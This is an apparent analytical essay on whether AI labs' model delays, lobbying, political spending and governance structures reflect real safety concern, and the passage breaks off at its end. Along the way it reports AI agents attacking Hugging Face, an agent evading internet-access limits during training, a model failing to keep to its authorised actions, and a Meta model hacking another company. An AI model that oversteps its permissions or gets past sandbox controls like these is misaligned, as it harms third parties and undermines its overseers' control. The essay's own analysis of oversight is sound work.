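Anthropic's longest delay, which came before any of these disclosures, involved Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had finished training a Mythos-class model in February. Until its safeguards were ready in June, he said, Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen cyber defences. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) also reports his claim that the four months gave many companies a head start against AI with strong hacking abilities.

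Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as the newsletter Tech Trenches quotes him. Four months is a long time in an industry where models that reached the top of Epoch AI's index typically stayed there for about seven weeks. Outsiders could see from April that the model existed and wasn't on general sale. The February date is harder to verify because it comes from Anthropic.

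A lab unconcerned about safety might have held Mythos back too, because criminals could have used it against Anthropic's own customers and the government might have stepped in. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the Commerce Department suspended the model's successor within days of its release. thezvi agrees that the choices Amodei cites as costly were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. thezvi does not say that holding back Mythos was one of these.

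The restriction also did not fully work. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The breach is a reason to doubt Anthropic's security, but it is weak evidence about the company's motives.

A much shorter delay in February 2025 may be just as revealing. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were about to release their own models. He delayed the launch almost a week for tests, which showed the model was less capable than his staff had feared.

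A week's delay is a small sacrifice, but the warning was internal, so Amodei could probably have ignored it without anyone outside finding out. If the story is accurate, his choice is better evidence of concern for safety than a longer pause after a public scandal would be. Amodei is one of the story's sources, and he told Bloomberg that the delay was painful.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved Astra

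OpenAI stopped work more than once in the two months after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

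The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

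Outsiders can't see OpenAI's computers, so they can't confirm that either pause happened as described or measure what OpenAI gave up. Both pauses also followed incidents that would have worried the company's lawyers as much as its safety researchers, so a lab that cared only about its reputation might have paused too, at least for a few weeks.

OpenAI's decision to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. KTVU reports that the company had planned to release the model in October, but stopped the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anyone can verify that the model didn't go on sale. OpenAI could instead have released it with a paragraph about the problem in the system card, as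 labs often do with troubling test results.

The cost was probably modest, though. GPT-6.2 Astra was out in November, so OpenAI lost at most two months of sales, and it could use much of what it had learned from the shelved model to build the next one. After a summer of bad headlines, another rogue model would also have badly damaged the company. Still, I expect many labs unconcerned about safety would have released the shelved model.

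### What Anthropic delayed in November

Some of the coverage of Amodei's second essay runs several different delays together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a release, but they apply to pretraining. Anthropic did three separate things:

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
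- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

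He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, close to the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. So the delay could decide who is in first place. But this calculation assumes that Anthropic makes no progress while it waits. Its researchers can keep improving their methods, and some of the safety work is on the training data itself.

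Anthropic has also reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A hundred people is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but the loss to model-building is bigger than that suggests, because many of them have skills that every lab is competing for. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, work that protects the business as well as the public.

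### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Staff can use the new model for safety and security work straight away.

Anthropic probably loses little by waiting, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and miss only the new model's improvement over it. If the new model made research 10% faster, a 14-day wait would lose 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 days of work at the old speed. If it doubled the speed of research, the wait would lose 14 days of such work. Anthropic would therefore lose more by following the rule as AI gets better at improving AI. The rule would also be most useful then, so keeping to it would be a much better signal.

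According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone checks the 14 days or keeps a public log of which projects used the new model.

### Doubts about the pretraining delay

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case for doubting the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. A company could announce a delay that it had planned all along, or one that a late delivery of chips had forced on it.

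One reply is that Anthropic described the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic could settle the matter by asking one of its three embedded evaluators, METR, SecureBio or Accenture, to confirm the dates. However, thezvi writes that labs aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

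In its earlier disclosure to investors, Anthropic explained the delay as a way to prevent theft of its model weights and intellectual property. Five weeks later, Amodei told the public that it was also about alignment. Both can be true, but a company unconcerned about catastrophe would also want to protect its most valuable asset, so the delay is weaker evidence of concern about safety than it would be if alignment were the only reason. Stolen weights are also a catastrophic risk, which makes the commercial and public interests hard to separate.

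Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Shortly before Opus 5.5 came out, three sources said Anthropic was considering a launch to counter GPT-6 Astra's momentum before the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

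This shows that Anthropic wasn't willing to give up its autumn sales, but the pretraining delay will probably still cost it revenue. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A model that starts training six weeks late will probably reach customers late, and the loss will show up in 2027. A pretraining delay may also reduce catastrophic risk more than a release delay does, because a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Amodei's separate pause on releases should reduce sales sooner, but we can't say by how much without knowing which models it affects.

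The timing also looks convenient. Amodei published the essay eleven days after the listing, and Anthropic's shares had risen 15.9% by the close that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors reward a lab for a delay, labs that are unconcerned about safety will be willing to announce one too. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

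We should judge Anthropic's motives by the cost it expected when it made the decision, in October at the latest. Its prospectus warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors. A company about to sell shares has little reason to volunteer that, though its lawyers have good reason to insist on it. The share price matters more for judging the next delay, because a lab that has seen this reaction could now expect investors to reward a pause, so the next one will be weaker evidence of concern for safety.

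Anthropic can also afford to wait. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and says it won't slow down on its own beyond taking in evaluators. The pretraining delay is a small exception. Companies tend to understate their sacrifices to investors and overstate them to the public, so Anthropic's true position may lie between the prospectus and the essay.

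### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and an example of Meta choosing to delay on its own helped his case. He also made the claim about six weeks after Meta disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company. His claim barely changes the estimate because it's unclear how long the delay lasted or what Meta fixed.

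The public evidence suggests that Google DeepMind has mostly favoured speed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. In September, Google's product lead Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google initially restricted access to one of the four models, Gemini 4 Argon, which may have been caution about what the model could do or an ordinary staged launch.

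It is unclear whether Google DeepMind or xAI has held back a model or paused training for safety, because outsiders can't tell an unannounced delay from a normal schedule. Anthropic had to describe its delay to investors because almost all of its revenue comes from AI, whereas a six-week delay at Google would hardly affect Alphabet's accounts. Musk says he supports slowing down, but a delay at xAI with a stated date and reason would be better evidence of that than his posts.

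### The Pentagon's terms

Krishan reports that in February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The company would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This sacrifice is one of the easier ones to verify, because the other party was a government department with no wish to make Anthropic look good. The refusal also angered a part of the government that regulates the company.

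Anthropic's refusal is better evidence that it will make sacrifices for its principles than that it worries about AI escaping human control, though few unconcerned companies would turn down their own government over such terms. A lab could object to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds and still think talk of extinction is silly. The ban on fully autonomous weapons is more closely connected to catastrophe, since it keeps a person in charge of decisions to kill.

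Anthropic still does military work. Krishan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military uses and formed defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told him the labs had abandoned the bans "one after the other".

Anthropic's red lines also allow a wide range of military uses. The Washington Post reported a possible link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that using it in the strike wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

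Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, objects that Anthropic limited types of use rather than outcomes. If Claude had picked the wrong target and an officer had approved it, nobody would have broken the rules. Any supplier of general-purpose software has trouble controlling how customers use it, but Anthropic chose to supply a military during a war and chose which limits to set. Its refusal in February shows that it will turn down some contracts, but not that it can see or prevent harm done under the ones it accepts.

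### Comparing the sacrifices

The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of how readily a lab that didn't care about catastrophe would have done the same thing.

| Act | How long | What prompted it | What outsiders can verify | Would an unconcerned lab do it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | About four months | Unfinished safeguards against hacking | That it wasn't on general sale from April to June | Some would |
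| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Fear of theft; alignment | Only that the prospectus mentions it | Some would |
| Anthropic waits before using new models for research | 14 days per model | A trial of its own proposal for a law | Nothing yet | Many would |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack | Very little | Many would |
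| OpenAI pauses training and testing in September | Unclear | An agent that evaded internet limits | Very little | Many would |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Two months at most before its successor | Its own safety tests | That it didn't release the model in October | Some would |
| Meta delays Muse | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Hard to say |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Since February 2026 | A demand for unrestricted use | The lost contract | Few would |

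In October, Amodei defended Anthropic on X with a longer list of nine costly decisions. One was a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. Others were strict filters on biology questions and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the company, the contribution was worth about $65 billion at the $1.3 trillion valuation Scripps News gave at the end of November, probably more than everything in the table combined.

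But the biology filters are better evidence of concern for safety than the most expensive items. The filters are meant to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and they annoy legitimate researchers, who can take their business to another lab. A company can give away stock without building its models any more carefully. Refusing Chinese customers costs revenue, but it also makes it harder for Chinese labs to study and copy Claude, so a purely commercial lab might do it.

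Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and had published his own list of Anthropic's actions. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin argued that Anthropic's staff would treat the same record at OpenAI as proof of recklessness. Amodei called several items on the list ordinary for a company like his. They may be, but they are also what a lab does to go faster, and the sacrifices look smaller by comparison.

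METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at the low end the figure would be about 60 weeks.

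## How do the labs act on laws that would bind them?

A law binds a lab even after its leaders change their minds. Anthropic could weaken its pause pledge by publishing a new version of its policy, but it can't rewrite a California statute. A lab that supports a strict law gives up some of its freedom for years, which a lab unconcerned about safety would rarely want to do.

A law also binds a lab's rivals, though, so it puts the lab at less of a disadvantage than a promise it keeps alone. A lab that already tests its models carefully might gain from a law that makes everyone else do the same. Support is therefore better evidence of concern when the law would make the lab do something new. Opposition is ambiguous too, since a leader who worries about safety might think a particular bill is badly written, so it helps to look at several bills.

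### Positions on particular laws

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was the strictest of the state bills discussed here. It would have required outside evaluations and incident reporting. SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies more on transparency. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also deal with the safety of frontier models. Federal preemption would stop states from making or enforcing such laws.

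Most of the positions on American laws in this table come from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence ends in June 2026.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed, August 2024 | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Musk supported it in a post on X |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed, September 2025 | No stance, but a letter urged the governor to avoid extra state rules | Its trade group TechNet opposed | No stance | No stance |
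| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None listed | None listed | Industry groups with ties to Google opposed | Opposed through three groups | No stance |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Its trade group CCIA opposed, May 2026 | Its trade group CCIA opposed, May 2026 | No stance |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Unclear | Endorsed, 9 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
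| Federal preemption | Opposed in 2025; Amodei opposed it again in November 2026 | Supported in 2025; now backs state laws until Congress acts | Called for federal leadership, 2025 | Supported, 2025 | No stance |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed one of three chapters |

Google and Meta often oppose bills through trade associations. This is weaker evidence of a company's position than a letter from the company itself, because some members may disagree with their association. But either company could have endorsed SB 315 in its own name, as OpenAI did.

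OpenAI backed four California bills on 9 September, and the governor signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI's support came too late to make much difference to those two.

None of the four bills would by itself make OpenAI hold back a dangerous model either. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic DNA, and SB 1119 covers children's safety on companion chatbots. OpenAI's earlier endorsement of SB 315 is better evidence of how it acts on laws that would bind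 it, since that bill is about frontier labs.

The Chinese labs have had little to do with these bills. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba helped draft a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. Neither standard deals with catastrophic risk. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai's Zhang Peng signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which is more than any American lab head has called for. His signature is some evidence that he takes the danger seriously, although Z.ai has not had to give anything up because of it so far.

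### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which describes how developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

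Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one most relevant to catastrophic risk. The three Chinese labs weren't on the list of signatories that month.

Signing is only modest evidence of concern, because the Act applies to a company whether or not it signs. The labs' actions while the EU was writing the Act are better evidence. In 2023, the year Altman asked the Senate to license powerful models, OpenAI lobbied EU officials to spare models like GPT-4 from strict obligations. Google DeepMind opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk, and Meta sought exemptions for open models. Mistral's Arthur Mensch said in 2025 that the Act was far from ideal but workable.

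### Who pays for the campaigns

Much of the money in American AI politics goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

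Leading the Future, the largest network, wants a single national framework and light regulation. Public First, its main rival, wants stricter rules and wants states to stay free to make their own.

| Giver | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
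| Anthropic | Public First Action, a non-profit in the Public First network | At least $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PACs | $1 million |
| Meta | American Tech Excellence, its own committee | $45 million |

The first three figures are from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Amodei's donation is from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, gives Meta's figure and lists the committee as dormant.

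The first two rows add up to $75 million. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98 million by 14 October, so one couple and one investment firm with its founders supplied almost all of it. In April the wider network said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the network's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays a finding that it routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

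OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. Anthropic's gifts came from the company itself, but it barred Public First Action from spending them on elections, Sledge reports. The restriction may have little effect, since a group that gets $40 million for other work can ask its other donors to pay for campaigns.

Supporters of regulation outspent Leading the Future's network on congressional races. By 20 October, groups that want stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million and the network had spent about $34 million, according to a CNBC analysis relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

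The biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. A committee in Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him, and one backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary 39% to 35%. In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races also lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

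Both sides plan to continue. Leading the Future has $30 million left, and Public First wants to make AI a central issue in the 2028 elections, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). One of Public First's goals for 2027 is a federal law that leaves states free to make their own rules.

### What the labs ask for now

On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. The company wants common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. It also wants models to be required to pass evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is a big change from May 2025, when Altman opposed pre-release approval.

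OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. But it also had to answer for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, was preparing for a stock listing, and faced a public that wanted action. In CNBC's survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. OpenAI also didn't name a federal bill or say what level of capability should trigger the rules, so it could support regulation in general and still oppose every actual bill over the details.

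Amodei's requests are more specific. In June he proposed mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay sets out five principles for a federal law, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarize:

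1. Labs assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the model. The government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the labs.
4. Labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
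5. Labs meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The second principle would restrict Anthropic the most, because an official could stop it from using a model it had already paid to train. The fourth would also go well beyond Anthropic's current practice of waiting 14 days.

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This is one of the more convincing parts of the proposal, because a company writing rules for its own convenience would probably ask for that protection in return, especially if it was already being sued.

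thezvi likes the principles but doubts that they would have much force. He thinks a lab that wanted to could easily game a risk report, and he points out that Anthropic already has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the policy it actually follows. Others want a much stronger law. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

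Until now, the labs have been able to ask for federal rules without much risk of getting them, but Congress may soon test how serious these requests are. Democrats take over both houses in January, and their leaders have called for a bill on AI's dangers (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

So far the federal government has only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors and to make sure their AI tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Signing it is very weak evidence of how worried a company is, since Meta signed even though Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia signed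 even though its chief executive opposes new regulation.

### Would the rules shut out smaller rivals?

Many critics suspect that the leading labs want regulation to protect themselves from competition. Mensch told Le Monde in 2026 that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that lock out smaller ones. Critics close to the White House make the same charge, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

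The labs reply that the rules would cover only the largest developers. OpenAI says they should apply to the handful of companies building the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models, and Amodei would exempt smaller companies. But an exemption wouldn't help a company trying to start building frontier models. If compliance cost $100 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but 20% of annual revenue for a challenger with $500 million in sales.

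Some of the proposed rules would probably help challengers, though. A federal waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, would slow the leader and let followers catch up. If it applied to every powerful model, the followers would have to wait too, and the leader could keep its lead.

The lobbying record also counts against the charge. If strict rules mainly protected large companies, we'd expect Google and Meta to welcome them, since both can easily afford to comply. Instead, they or their trade groups opposed SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic has built its reputation on being careful, so it could still gain from rules that Google dislikes.

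Hot Air instead complains that the outside evaluators would come from a network of safety organisations with funding or personal ties to Anthropic. It exaggerates when it claims that Anthropic and its associates control that whole network, but the conflict of interest is a fair concern. A law could address it by having government agencies run the tests, which Amodei's second principle allows, or by setting independence requirements for auditors, as AB 1405 does.

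Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company he thinks is winning the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution. Even so, it is reasonable to want someone other than these companies to write the law.

### Whose lobbying matches their words?

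Anthropic's lobbying mostly matches its warnings. It has endorsed two state safety laws, opposed preemption and given at least $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Its record is weakest on SB 1047, the strictest bill, which Amodei cautiously supported after the company had asked for changes.

Meta's lobbying also matches its leader's views. Zuckerberg plays down the risk, and his company has lobbied against safety laws in California, New York and Europe. Mistral's leaders are similarly dismissive, though the company signed the EU code.

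Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, wants a federal standards body to test models before release, while Google and its trade groups have fought state bills that would require less. Someone could consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones. But Hassabis doesn't control Alphabet's lobbying, so Google may not back a law that he supports.

The mismatch at xAI is mostly that the company took no public position on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, even though Musk had shown some independence by backing SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it.

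OpenAI is the hardest to judge, because its position changed during 2026. Until 2025 its lobbying contradicted its warnings. It now asks Congress to require testing before release, but its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a group that the Future of Life Institute describes as fighting that kind of requirement. The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of giving another $25 million, which suggests the change may be real. Support for a specific federal bill with thresholds that would cover OpenAI's next model would be much better evidence.

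## Who inside a lab can stop a model, and do they share the concern?

Until Congress gives officials the power to block a dangerous model, people inside the labs will decide whether to stop one. The chief executive of any leading lab can do so. If someone else wants to stop a model and the chief executive doesn't, the outcome depends on who has the final say and who can fire whom.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, which covers a lab's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba got a D-, and the other four labs failed.

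### Anthropic's founders

The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework left the final decision on a model's safeguards to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company follows the framework. Jared Kaplan took over that job from Sam McCandlish in 2024. Both are co-founders with about as much stock as Amodei, so he would find it hard to bully either of them, but people who have worked together for so long may share blind spots.

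A board of seven directors sits above them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders effectively choose the other three through a special share that Anthropic created for its listing.

Accounts of the founders' power at Anthropic differ because some measure ownership and others measure votes. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven founders own about 10% of the company. But Founder LLC, which they own together, holds a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through their own shares. If all seven agreed, they would control 50.1 + (7 × 1.6) =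 61.3% of the vote on those matters.

Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if no majority forms, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, and that the share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If exactly three were left, two of them would be a majority and could direct half the vote.

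Investors can't vote to make Anthropic release a model. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but the shares Anthropic issues to such partners have almost no voting rights.

Anthropic's board could face more pressure from the company's bills than from its shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its cash reserves would cover almost twice that first payment, even with no sales. The directors could therefore afford to stop a model for several months, but if they stopped development for several years, they would have to break contracts or find someone else to use the computers.

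### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic's trust can't halt a training run. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that the trust can't fire Amodei either. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then fire him or order him to hold back a model.

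This works only if the trust fills its seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust still hadn't replaced him by 7 October. At that time the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three remaining trust-elected directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted to go ahead, he would have decided. He would probably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in a vote on a model.

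The backgrounds of Anthropic's trustees also matter. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government. The fifth seat was empty in late October. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can recognize a bad risk without being machine learning researchers, but those without that background have to rely more on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

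The three directors elected by October also made their careers outside AI safety. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell worked in the first Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Standard also reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Nominating committees normally vet candidates for the board, which at Anthropic oversees her and her brother.

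It is less clear who could overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders do it, but the agreement governing the trust wasn't public. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees have a class of share that gives them votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This probably gives more weight to staff who believe in the mission, but it also favours early employees, who have more stock to pledge.

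Anthropic's structure strongly protects a pause that the founders support. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trust considered too dangerous, the trust would need to fill its seats and find four directors willing to act to stop them, and it could expect the founders to fight back.

### OpenAI's committee

At OpenAI a decision about a dangerous model can pass through four levels:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do.
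2. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can overrule the group.
3. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the limits of OpenAI's own framework.
4. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, who can fire Altman.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the advisory group. That would help if the group's members were willing to say no. But they work for Altman, so they might not use a formal veto even if they had one.

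OpenAI's safety committee is more independent. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee can halt releases. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. When the directors decide on safety, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On paper, the committee has more power to stop a model than Anthropic's trust does, because it can block a particular model without firing anyone.

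Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the committee because they would be checking decisions they had helped to make. The committee also depends on the company for information, and in July OpenAI itself didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the alarm before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Their advice evidently influenced the decision, even though Altman was free to ignore it.

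### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this, and no investor had a vote. He was back within five days, and three of the four had left the board.

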